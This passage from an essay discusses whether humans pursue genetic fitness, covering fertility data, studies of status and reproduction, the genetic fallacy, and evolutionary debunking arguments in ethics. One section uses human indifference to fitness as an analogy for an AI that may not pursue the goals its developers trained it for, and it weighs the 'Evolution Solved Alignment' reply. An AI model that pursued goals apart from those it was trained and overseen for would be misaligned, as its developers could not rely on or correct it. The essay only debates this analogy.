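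Newer data suggest an even faster fall. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They estimate that the world's fertility rate for 2026 is no more than 2.19, against a UN projection of 2.23, and that the world needs a rate of about 2.20 to replace its population because more children die in poor countries. They acknowledge that the gap is within measurement error. Low fertility is no longer limited to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand.

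A low birth rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't pursuing fitness, since they might be having as many children as they can support. But Symons points out that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have many fewer children than they know they could. They know this because some couples of ordinary means have very large families. The Hutterites, a North American farming sect that rejected contraception, averaged around ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century, and their neighbours could see this but didn't copy them.

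Sperm donation is a still clearer case, because it takes the donor only a few hours and other people feed and educate the children. If men wanted fitness, clinics could charge them to donate, but in the United States clinics pay donors. Only a few men donate on an enormous scale. In 2023 a court in The Hague banned one man from donating to any more would-be parents after he had fathered at least 550 children. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he wants children because he likes them and feels some vague moral obligations around them, but that he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. His wish for children is closer to a wish for fitness than his sex drive is, but it still isn't aimed at fitness.

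#### Small families as an investment

Parents who have few children might be pursuing fitness over a longer period. Spending more on each child might make the children so successful that the parents eventually have more descendants. A couple that has two children instead of four will have more grandchildren only if the two have, on average, more than twice as many children each as the four would have had.

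Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in 2012 with records of 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People with small families and high social positions had descendants who did better at school and earned more, and the researchers traced these advantages across four generations. Having a small family helped most when the family was already well off. But the descendants of small or well-off families did not have more children, and having fewer children strongly predicted having fewer descendants in the long run.

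The study followed people in one country during decades without famine or war on its soil, so it can't rule out that a small, rich family has a reproductive advantage in a disaster that comes once in several centuries. It also measured outcomes rather than motives, and parents who wanted descendants might have misjudged how to get them. But if that were the explanation, the findings would probably bother parents of small families whose children have turned out well, and there is little sign that they do.

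#### Status without extra children

Evolutionary biologists expected high-status men to have more children than other men, because in many societies they do. In 1986 Daniel Vining argued that this relationship had disappeared or reversed in modern societies. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that tries to explain human social behavior through natural selection.

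A 1993 study by Daniel Pérusse suggested a solution. He asked a representative sample of men in Quebec about their sex lives and their children. The men's status did not correlate with how many children they had. But when he used their reports to estimate how many conceptions they would probably have caused without contraception, status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation. Pérusse concluded that contraception and monogamy had broken the connection between status and offspring. Men may exaggerate in surveys, and high-status men could exaggerate more, so the 62 per cent figure deserves some caution. But the pattern is what one would expect of adaptation-executers, since the men kept up the behavior that used to produce children after it had stopped producing them.

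Vining's generalisation was also too broad. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found in 2008 that among British men born in one week of 1958, those with higher incomes had more children on average, mainly because fewer of them were childless. Income may help a man find a partner, and partners often want children, so a man could have more children without earning money for the sake of his genes.

Drug use provides an example from outside industrial society. Symons describes Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, and their health suffered badly. Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day to get enough to smoke for the next twelve hours. Men who smoked tended to have fewer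 possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to obtain wives. Someone who thinks people pursue fitness needs a special explanation for this behavior. Symons doesn't find it puzzling, because no theory of adaptation implies that smoking should help people reproduce.

### Societies where behavior does raise reproduction

Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior affects survival and reproduction, have plenty of evidence that points the other way. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found that higher-status men had more reproductive success. The average correlation was about 0.19, which means status accounts for under 4 per cent of the variation. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed someone had more children than other men of about the same age. John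 and Stamati Crook examined data on Tibetan families in which brothers share a wife and concluded that the practice promotes fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans have lived in. They took the central Darwinian prediction to be that humans try, consciously or unconsciously, to optimise their reproductive success.

Symons argues that counting offspring is a poor way to study adaptations, let alone motives. The design of the eye's lens makes it obvious that the lens is for focusing light, without any count of children. A count can also mislead. Even if fever helps fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they were the sickest to begin with. A trait may go with having more children only because something else causes both. Counts can also leave out the dead, as Chagnon's did, because he compared living men. A man who joined raids and died at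 twenty would have lowered the average for violent men had he been included.

The Tibetan data are a harder case for Symons than he allows. He observes that the conditions the Crooks describe include taxation, landlords and inherited estates, none of which is old enough for selection to have built a mechanism specifically for it. But if people behave in ways that raise their fitness even under such new conditions, that is what a general drive for fitness would lead us to expect. Symons replies that almost any mechanism could have produced a successful result. This seems fair, because the Tibetan families could have had a more ordinary reason. Brothers who marry one woman can keep the family farm in one piece, and parents who dread poverty would want that even if they never thought about how many grandchildren they would have.

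The two sides measure different things. Behavioral ecologists measure whether a behavior goes with more reproduction in the place and period studied. It can do so whether people are adaptation-executers or fitness-maximisers, especially where life still resembles the conditions in which the relevant drives evolved. To learn what people are pursuing, we have to look at cases where satisfying a familiar drive and reproducing more require different behavior. In the cases above, people usually follow the drive.

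### Whether evolution succeeded with humans

The same facts bear on the argument about AI that Sotala disputed, which treats humans' indifference to fitness as a warning that an AI may not pursue what its developers train it for. The post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that the analogy with evolution supports the opposite conclusion. It measures success by the number of gene copies and scores humans more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. That is about right for chimpanzees, which number a few hundred thousand, while the United Nations estimated the human population at 8.2 billion in 2024.

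The post also argues that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we should find ruins left by extinct intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. None have been found. But this is weak evidence, because there would also be no ruins if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build cities. And widespread low fertility in humans is only a few generations old.

Several commenters object to the score, saying that selection favours genes that increase their *relative* frequency, whatever happens to the total. One imagines a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, though every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread to everyone, even if this drives the species extinct, and gene B will disappear. So selection can't have been favouring a large total, at least while the environment can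 support only a fixed number of individuals. By the relative measure, educated people with access to contraception who have one or two children are doing badly, and they often know it. The post's author answers that such details don't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure.

The commenters seem right about selection, and the author is right that the human population has grown enormously, but neither point settles what people want. John Tooby himself accepted, according to Symons, that people can't have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of agriculture, given how many more of them there are. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* would rather measure success by total body mass. Cattle beat humans on that measure because humans breed them for food, which doesn't show that cattle want there to be more cattle.

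The growth of the human population also required much less reproduction than its size suggests. If there were five million people twelve thousand years ago, reaching 8.2 billion took average growth of about 0.06 per cent a year, or 1.6 per cent per 25-year generation. Couples needed an average of about 2.03 children who lived to have children of their own, compared with the 2 that would have kept the population level. People who just wanted sex and looked after their babies could easily have managed that. Growth may also end this century. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports a projection by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick of a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Population size can support the post's claim that human drives have been compatible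 with reproduction so far, but it provides little evidence about the next century.

The post's most relevant claim for the person who mourned the family's blood is that some people consciously try to spread their genes. It suggests that the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines and legacies, did something like this. Continuing a bloodline is probably the nearest thing to fitness that people have commonly wanted. But noble families often passed everything to the eldest legitimate son, and an illegitimate son, who carried just as many of his father's genes, might inherit nothing. A duke who wanted fitness would have welcomed many illegitimate children, provided that they cost him little and did well. Many dukes did father illegitimate children, but they didn't usually regard them as continuing the line.

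Some commenters expect selection to correct low fertility by favouring people who want children more strongly. It might, if that wish is heritable and the conditions last long enough. Future people could then care more about having children than people do now, and a few might care about their genes. Those concerns would give them a reason to serve fitness, but wouldn't give one to anyone alive today.

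On present evidence, people don't aim at fitness, and the father who says he wants his daughter to live because he loves her is describing his motive correctly. This doesn't mean people should keep every motive they have. The Efe smoker's craving was as much his own as his affection for his children, and he might reasonably have wished to be rid of it. The evidence also doesn't rule out that people ought to pursue fitness, or that they might accept it as an aim if they thought about it carefully. Someone who holds that a value's origin reveals its proper aim can accept the fertility statistics and still say that most people are pursuing the wrong aim.

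## Deciding what the origin of a value proves

A critic could accept that parents love their children for the children's own sake and still argue that parents ought to aim at spreading their genes, since selection produced that love because it spread copies of genes. The critic is claiming that the history of a value proves what people ought to pursue.

### The genetic fallacy in both directions

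The goal of walking 10,000 steps a day became popular through a pedometer that a Japanese company began selling in 1965 under a name meaning "ten-thousand-step meter". This history doesn't change how walking affects the heart. Someone who concludes from it that walking so much does them no good has committed the *genetic fallacy*, which is accepting or rejecting a claim only because of its origin, when that origin has no bearing on its merit.

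"Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler accused a popular history of philosophy of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", and Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed the mistake in a 1934 logic textbook. They were concerned with people who confuse the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure.

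Some textbooks define the genetic fallacy as rejecting an idea because it has a bad source. Klement observes that if origins are irrelevant, accepting an idea because it has a good source must be equally wrong. He imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If she had taken it even though it cost her donations, people might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make the position right.

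People make both mistakes with natural selection. Some say that family affection is a trick we should discard, because selection produced it. Others say that selection produced it for the sake of fitness, so we should serve fitness. The regress argument has the second form, since it gives fitness authority over a value because of how the value arose. The two groups agree about the history and give opposite advice, so each must be adding an assumption that doesn't come from biology, either that we should distrust selection as a source of values or that we should obey it.

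A fallacy about claims can involve affection, even though affection itself is neither true nor false. "This affection is worth having" and "this affection should serve fitness" are claims, and people offer the history of affection as a reason to believe them.

### When an origin is evidence

Some appeals to origin are sound. Yudkowsky, in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody can check all the lines of play behind one of its moves, so a spectator who trusts the move is relying on what kind of program chose it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream. Dreams are poor evidence about chemistry, but chemists have since tested the structure so thoroughly that its origin no longer matters. For Yudkowsky, it is a fallacy to present an idea's origin as settling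 the question when the idea has other support.

The walker's target illustrates both cases. Plenty of other evidence shows that walking is healthy. But someone who chose 10,000 steps over 7,000 only because they assumed that doctors had calculated the figure has lost their reason for choosing it, though they haven't learned that the figure is wrong. Amanda Paluch and colleagues pooled 15 studies in 2022 and found that the risk of death levelled off at 6,000 to 8,000 steps a day for people aged 60 and over, and at 8,000 to 10,000 for younger adults, so the figure in the pedometer's name is at the top of the range for the younger group.

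Klement uses a magic eight-ball to explain why a bad source doesn't show that a claim is false. The ball answers yes-or-no questions at random, so it is right about half the time. To infer from a claim's source that the claim is false, one would need a source that is wrong much more often than right, and such sources are rare. Sources that are usually right, such as eyesight in good light, are common. Klement concludes that an origin is more likely to be good evidence for a claim than against it.

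The argument for fitness uses an origin to support an aim, so it works only if that origin is a reliable guide to what people should aim at. Selection is a good guide to some things. Human disgust at faeces, for example, is evidence that faeces can make people ill, and a traveller who wants to stay healthy can sensibly pay attention to it. But selection would be an equally good guide to aims only if it had favoured them because they were worth having, and it favoured whatever led to more copies of genes, including jealousy. The origin of a value can therefore be evidence about what helped people reproduce in the past, but it doesn't show that they should try to reproduce more now.

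Someone who wants to discard every value that selection produced has a similar problem. They would need to show that selection usually produces bad values, but it produced parental care as well as jealousy.

Sometimes a value does depend entirely on its source. Suppose a woman believes that she must never sell the family farm, because her grandfather told her that an ancestor had sworn to keep it in the family. Then she finds letters showing that her grandfather bought the farm in 1931 and invented the oath. If the oath was her only reason for keeping the farm, she no longer has one, though she would still have a reason if her brother made his living there. A father who learns why selection favoured parental love doesn't lose his reason for loving his daughter, because he never loved her on account of a belief about where the love came from.

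A belief's origin is also relevant when somebody has already used it to defend the belief. Klement, writing before the 2004 Olympics, imagines being sure that Athens will host them but not remembering how he knows. He can reason that he probably read it somewhere reliable, and a critic can fairly reply by showing that he got the idea in some other way. People argue similarly that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, because nearly everyone thinks so and so many people wouldn't unless it were true. Natural selection offers another explanation of the agreement, which weakens this argument but doesn't show that parents owe their children nothing extra.

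### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

Two other objections to moral arguments from biology are easy to confuse with the genetic fallacy.

Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take his point to be that factual premises alone never entail an "ought". This applies even when the facts don't concern origins, as in "Sperm donors leave more copies of their genes, so men ought to donate sperm". The genetic fallacy, in turn, doesn't require an "ought". A chemist would commit it by rejecting the benzene ring because the idea came to Kekulé in a dream.

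G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) introduced the term *naturalistic fallacy* for defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant. If "good" meant "raises fitness", asking whether something that raises fitness is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask whether it was good for one sperm donor to father 550 children. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had assumed what he needed to prove, since two things can be identical even though it makes sense to ask whether they are. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists showed that it is. Frankena's objection seems right, so Moore's test can't rule out every theory that equates goodness with a natural property. But someone who equates goodness with fitness still has to argue for it, as chemists had to argue that water is H₂O.

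The word "morality" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes an empirical sense, the moral judgments and feelings people actually have, from a normative sense, how people ought to live. Biologists who explain how morality evolved are using the empirical sense. FitzPatrick says that conclusions about how to live don't follow straightforwardly from their explanations.

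Adding the premise that people ought to adopt the ends their traits were selected for would close Hume's gap. But this premise gives those ends authority because of their history. Unless a defender of fitness can explain why history should give them that authority, the argument still commits the genetic fallacy.

### Whether "supposed to" gives anyone a reason

Biological function seems to offer a way to get from facts to values. "A heart is supposed to pump blood" sounds like an evaluation, but on the aetiological account it follows from facts about why hearts exist. Clocks are similar, since anyone who knows what a clock is knows that it ought to tell the time.

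But a standard for judging something doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. During many bypass operations, surgeons stop the patient's heart and a machine pumps the blood instead. The heart isn't doing what it is supposed to do, but the patient has no reason to object. After a kidney transplant, doctors prescribe drugs to keep the patient's immune system from attacking the new organ, as it may do because it is supposed to attack foreign tissue. The malaria parasite has proteins whose function is to help it evade the immune system, and nobody has a reason to help those proteins work better.

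Doctors usually have a reason to keep a heart pumping because its owner wants to live. A heart's function and its owner's interests coincide so often that the two are easy to confuse.

The evolutionary function of a value can differ from what the person who holds it has reason to want, as in adoption. Even if the function of parental love is to spread the parent's genes, that gives an adoptive mother no reason to love her child less, unless she already had a reason to want her genes spread.

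### Richards's defence of evolutionary ethics

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986) that facts about evolution can justify moral conclusions. He answered five critics the same year in *Justification Through Biological Faith*. The philosopher Michael Ruse, in The New Atlantis (2017), counts him among those who deny or downgrade the distinction between "is" and "ought".

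Richards asks readers to grant that selection acting on families and groups made people care about the welfare of their community, help others at some disadvantage to themselves, and approve of those who do the same. He wants to show what would follow if this were true, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

Richards starts from the fact that arguments need rules as well as premises. From "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", people infer that the match is off. The rule they use, *modus ponens*, is not a third premise. He suggests that people have also evolved to reason by a moral rule, which takes them from "this action would help the community" to "I ought to do it". Someone who sees a child drowning can then infer directly, "I ought to try to save this child". A critic who asks what justifies the moral rule has to say what justifies the rules of logic, and Richards thinks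 philosophers defend those, too, by appealing to facts.

For anyone who rejects the moral rule, Richards also argues that people ought to act altruistically because they have evolved to be altruistic. He relies on a general principle that if something is fundamentally of a certain kind, it ought to act accordingly.

The comparison with logic has some force, because nobody can argue without relying on a rule they haven't proved. But some of Richards's own evidence counts against him. To show that people lapse from logic as well as from morality, he cites a 1983 study of scientists who had no training in logic. Eleven per cent failed to recognise *modus ponens* as valid, and almost 60 per cent failed to recognise *modus tollens*, the rule that lets someone infer from "if it rains, the match is off" and "the match is on" that it isn't raining. Logicians could call these scientists mistaken,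 rather than doubt *modus tollens*, because a valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whether or not people are disposed to accept it. The moral rule would also need a standard besides what people are disposed to accept, and their having evolved to follow it doesn't supply one.

The principle about what people fundamentally are has a more serious problem. Alan Gewirth, one of the five critics, pointed out that evolution can explain murderous impulses as well as kind ones. Richards replied that different selection pressures produced the two. That difference may explain where each came from, but it doesn't show which to follow. Richards accepts that evolution also gave people many selfish urges, and if those are fundamental too, then under his principle people should act selfishly. Anyone who picks out altruism as the fundamental trait seems to have already judged that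 it is better.

The principle may also sound plausible because "ought" can express an expectation, as in "the train ought to be here by noon". People expect wolves to hunt in packs without thinking they have a duty to.

Richards counts an act as moral if the person means to serve the community's welfare, and he leaves it to culture and reason to determine what that welfare requires. By this standard, an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for the sake of the community could be acting morally. Richards accepts this, but many people would take it as evidence that good motives are not enough to make an act moral.

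Even if all these objections fail, Richards's argument doesn't support serving fitness. He says there would be nothing moral about jumping into Lake Michigan to save a drowning philosopher if he did it because he expected the same in return. His genes may "hope" for a return, he says, but what matters morally is what the person hopes for. By that standard, a woman who rescued her nephew only to preserve their shared genes would not be acting morally either. Richards wants people to act on the concern for others that selection produced. In the bloodline chain, that concern is closer to attachment and mutual support than to copies of genes.

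### A test for appeals to origin

To test an appeal to a value's origin, someone tracing the value can first state what the origin is supposed to show. It might be meant to show that the value is a mistake, that it has a particular proper aim, or only how people came to have it. They can then set the origin aside and ask what else supports that conclusion and what else supports the value.

A person with the family attachment in the bloodline chain may be told that it is worthless because it is only a product of selection. They can set that history aside and notice that they still enjoy their relatives' company and that their children still need care. They may also be told that the attachment's proper aim is to copy genes, but without the history, most people have no reason to adopt that aim. A man who has always wanted hundreds of descendants does have a reason, but it comes from that wish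 rather than from evolutionary history.

The original wish for the family's blood to continue fails because it depended on a false belief about heredity, which would be a problem whatever the wish's history.

Yudkowsky warns that people who look for other support for ideas they already hold find it everywhere, and he advises suspicion when all the ideas from a discredited source still seem right. One reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* described a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. The reader stopped trusting him but still took some of his claims as fact, having forgotten where they came from. So someone who reviews a dozen values learned from a discredited teacher and finds good independent reasons for all twelve should probably check again. Rejecting all twelve would be no better, since even an unreliable teacher is sometimes right.

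Values that selection produced pose a further difficulty because selection may also have shaped the judgments people use to check them. A mother might defend her love for her son by saying that his happiness matters. But parents who thought so probably took better care of their children and left more descendants. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from explanations like this one.

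## Testing a value against evolutionary debunking arguments

Selection would have favoured parents who believed that their children's happiness mattered, even if the belief had been false. According to an *evolutionary debunking argument*, a belief about value loses its justification if selection produced it regardless of whether it was true. This reasoning isn't an instance of the genetic fallacy if the belief's origin bears on how likely the belief is to be true.

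### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets it out in three lines.

1. *Causal premise.* People hold a belief about value because it seems intuitively right to them, and evolution explains why it seems right.
2. *Epistemic premise.* Evolution is not a process that tracks the truth about value.
3. So people are not justified in holding the belief.

Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin is using a process that doesn't track the truth. Kahane calls such processes "off track". A person who learns that an off-track process produced one of their beliefs can't justifiably keep it on that basis.

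Evidence of this sort is *undercutting*: it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. The blog post *On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009) recounts an example that the philosopher Richard Joyce gave in 2006. One imaginary pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he won. Joyce claims that someone who found out they had taken the first pill should start to doubt that Napoleon lost. The discovery takes away their grounds for the belief, but it can't show that the belief is false, because Napoleon did lose. They can get new grounds by opening a history book.

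The causal premise holds only if an off-track process explains a belief so fully that nothing is left for a truth-tracking process to explain. An off-track factor somewhere in the belief's history is not enough. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx might then have looked for good reasons for those views and kept them because he found some.

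Debunking is therefore most effective where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition, as they do when they say that pain is bad. It also doesn't matter much whether the intuition is an adaptation. Kahane points out that if genetic drift produced it, the process was even more like flipping a coin. So a value that is a by-product of selection may escape the regress to fitness and still be open to debunking.

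### Joyce's case against moral belief

Joyce applies the argument to all of morality. According to Selim Berker's lecture notes, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), Joyce begins with help for relatives, which Hamilton's rule explains, and then turns to help for people who are likely to return it. He then considers what sort of mind would help reliably. A creature that helped in order to spread its genes would have to know about genes. One that merely wanted to help might fail to do so when it was tired or tempted by something else. Joyce suggests that selection disposed people to believe that they are *required* to help, whatever they want.

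This explanation doesn't assume that any duties exist. If believing in duties made our ancestors cooperate, it did so whether or not the duties were real. Berker stresses that Joyce's argument depends on the claim that moral beliefs would have been just as useful if they had been false, because showing that a belief was useful isn't enough to debunk it. Mathematical beliefs were presumably useful too, but a forager who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out benefited from believing that one was still inside only because it was true.

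To show why that would matter, Joyce describes John, who is paranoid and believes that Sally is out to get him. His psychiatrist reports that he would believe this whatever she did. Joyce concludes that John's belief gives nobody any reason to think that Sally is plotting. The comparison doesn't fit every moral belief, since people often change their minds about whether an act was cruel when they learn more about it. It fits better for basic convictions, such as that cruelty is wrong, which don't seem to depend on any discovery.

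Joyce also holds that moral beliefs are probably false, and for this he needs a separate reason to doubt that there are any duties. Likewise, John's belief would probably be false only if it was already unlikely that Sally was out to get him. Berker objects that Joyce's reason, if good, would establish the conclusion without appealing to evolution. Even so, Joyce doesn't want people to abandon morality. Kahane reports that Joyce thinks they may have practical reasons to keep it as a useful fiction.

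### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses a similar story to argue against *realism* about value, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. For a realist, cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it after full reflection.

Street's opening premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have believed the opposite, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to protect their young and to help those who have helped them. Street thinks that selection shaped tendencies simpler than moral judgments, such as an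 animal's feeling that a threat to its young calls for a response, and that these tendencies then influenced the judgments people came to make. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a fully formed moral judgment. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human ideas about infanticide would probably be different.

A realist has to say how this influence is related to the independent truths about value, and Street argues that neither available answer works.

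If there is no relation, selection has pushed human values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. In the same way, most human value judgments are probably wrong. A realist could object that people also reflect on their values, and that reflection can correct them. Street replies that people reflect on values by testing some value judgments against others. If selection distorted all the judgments people started with, it also distorted the ones they use for testing.

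Suppose instead that there is a relation, and that our ancestors did better because they could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival *adaptive link account*, value judgments helped our ancestors by prompting useful responses to their circumstances, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. For example, judging that a favour deserves a favour in return led people to return favours, and they gained from cooperation as a result.

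Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. First, it doesn't need independent truths about value in addition to the behaviour. Second, it is clearer about how the benefit arose. A fire or a predator can kill a creature that fails to notice it, but nobody has explained how an unnoticed truth about value could. Third, it explains more, such as why people everywhere tend to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. A realist who thinks this belief is false can't say that people hold it because it is true, but the adaptive link account can say that the tendency directed help toward relatives and those likely to return it.

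Some realists still defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. Tracking looks most plausible for a realist who identifies moral facts with ordinary facts, such as facts about which practices keep a group cooperating, since noticing those would have been useful. But Street can then ask why those facts, rather than others, determine what is good. If the answer depends on what people care about, the view is no longer realist in her sense.

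Street and Joyce agree that science can explain moral belief without mentioning moral truth. Joyce thinks that people who use moral language claim to describe independent truths, so he becomes a sceptic about morality. Street finds it implausible that nearly all value judgments are mistaken, and takes the dilemma as a reason to reject realism instead.

### Local arguments

Joyce's argument applies to all moral beliefs and Street's to all beliefs about value, so both are *global*. A *local* argument challenges some beliefs and relies on others. A local argument would be more useful to someone tracing a particular value, since a global one can't help them choose between two links in a chain.

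The psychologist Joshua Greene offers a local argument about killing. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man in front of it to save the five. Greene's explanation, as Kahane summarises it, is that violence at close quarters is very old, so selection gave people a strong aversion to it, whereas killing from a distance with machinery is too recent for an aversion to have evolved. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, adds that it can make no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Greene and Singer think this counts against *deontology*, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

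Greene's claim about what triggers the aversion has some experimental support. In a 2009 study by Greene and his colleagues, 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. More than a third still objected when nobody touched the man, so an aversion to hands-on violence can't be the whole explanation. The experiment measured what people judge now, so it can't show that selection is responsible. Singer's remark that the method of killing doesn't matter is itself a moral judgment. Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends mainly on this judgment, and he seems right, because someone who already accepts it has a reason to discount the intuition whatever its history.

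In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use an evolutionary debunking argument against partiality. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, had found it equally rational to pursue one's own good and everyone's, and never managed to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that evolution can settle the matter. Selection explains why people favour themselves and their families. It doesn't explain the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's, since someone who lived by it would often help strangers at the expense of relatives. They think people grasp the principle by reason, a capacity that selection favoured because it is useful in general.

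This argument depends on two empirical claims, that selection can explain the partial beliefs and that it can't explain the impartial one. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that these claims separate egoism from impartial benevolence as neatly as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hoped. Selection would have favoured people who cared about themselves and their relatives. It would not have favoured complete impartiality or pure egoism, the principle that people have reason to pursue only their own good. So an egoist can also claim to have found the principle by reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that the world's religious and philosophical traditions agree on benevolence. Crisp answers that most of those traditions base duties on particular roles and relationships, which is very different from holding that everyone's good counts equally.

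Crisp has nonetheless moved toward their side since 2012. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants waste good things for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own interests, and he doubts the first group's rationality more. But because equally capable philosophers disagree, he recommends suspending judgment on who is right and studying how moral beliefs and disagreements arise.

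### How far the argument spreads

A local debunking argument works only if it doesn't also debunk the beliefs its proponent wants to keep. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument fails this test. Even if selection doesn't explain the belief that everyone's good counts equally, that principle gives no guidance until people know what is good for anyone. The obvious candidates are pleasure and freedom from pain, but the belief that pain is bad has one of the clearest evolutionary explanations, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants. If explaining partiality by selection debunks it, then explaining the belief that pain is bad in the same way should debunk that too, leaving no account of what is good for the principle to apply to.

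De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being equally, people can go on comparing the theories as before. Kahane answers with the example of a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is so great. When they learn that they believe he is great only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think so, rather than resume the discussion on equal terms.

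Extending a debunked belief to more cases doesn't justify it either. Kahane imagines a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone tells him that his garden isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting his own grass was pointless, counting everyone's is too. Similarly, if care for one's own family has no justification, extending that care to all of humanity won't justify it.

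A realist could defend the belief that pain is bad by saying that everyone who has been in pain knows this directly. Street thinks this can't save realism. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. If pain is only the sensation, it is hard to see what is bad about it for someone who doesn't mind it. If pain has to include minding the sensation, its badness depends partly on an attitude, which is what realists deny. A realist could answer that minding a sensation is different from judging it to be bad, and that realism only requires the truth about value to be independent of people's judgments. This answer would defend the badness of pain, but not the value of loyalty or honour.

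The argument might also apply beyond value. A common objection, which Berker discusses in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that if the dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, because selection presumably shaped people's sense of what counts as good evidence too. Street accepts that her dilemma extends this far. The extension would be worse for a sceptic like Joyce, because someone who has no reason to believe anything has no reason to accept a debunking argument.

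### Replies to the global argument

Some critics reject the causal premise. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about whether morality evolved as Street and Joyce suppose. Kahane thinks it extremely implausible that evolution directly explains all beliefs about value, since they vary so much between societies and periods. These doubts weaken the global argument more than they protect any particular value, because the values biologists can explain best are those most central to family life.

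FitzPatrick makes a related reply in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017). Evolution gave people the capacities they use in mathematics, but a full explanation of why mathematicians believe a theorem has to include the proof. Likewise, if there are good moral reasons and people sometimes recognise them, selection and upbringing alone can't fully explain their moral beliefs. *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011), a critique of Joyce, argues similarly that developed moral traditions can put an evolved moral sense to new uses.

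Street's point about distorted tools applies here, since moral reasoning has to start from some moral judgments. But people also began with crude intuitions about number, and FitzPatrick's comparison with mathematics shows that Street can't assume reasoning never improves on its starting points. However, mathematicians who start in different places generally end up agreeing, and moral philosophers often don't, so the comparison supports reasoning in general more than it supports any disputed moral conclusion.

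*Third-factor* accounts accept that selection didn't track moral truth, but deny that the beliefs it favoured overlap with moral truth by coincidence. They explain the overlap by a third factor connected to both, just as two clocks can agree because the same person set them. David Enoch proposed in 2010 that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, those beliefs will tend to fit with what is good. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, treats these accounts as one of three main kinds of reply to debunkers.

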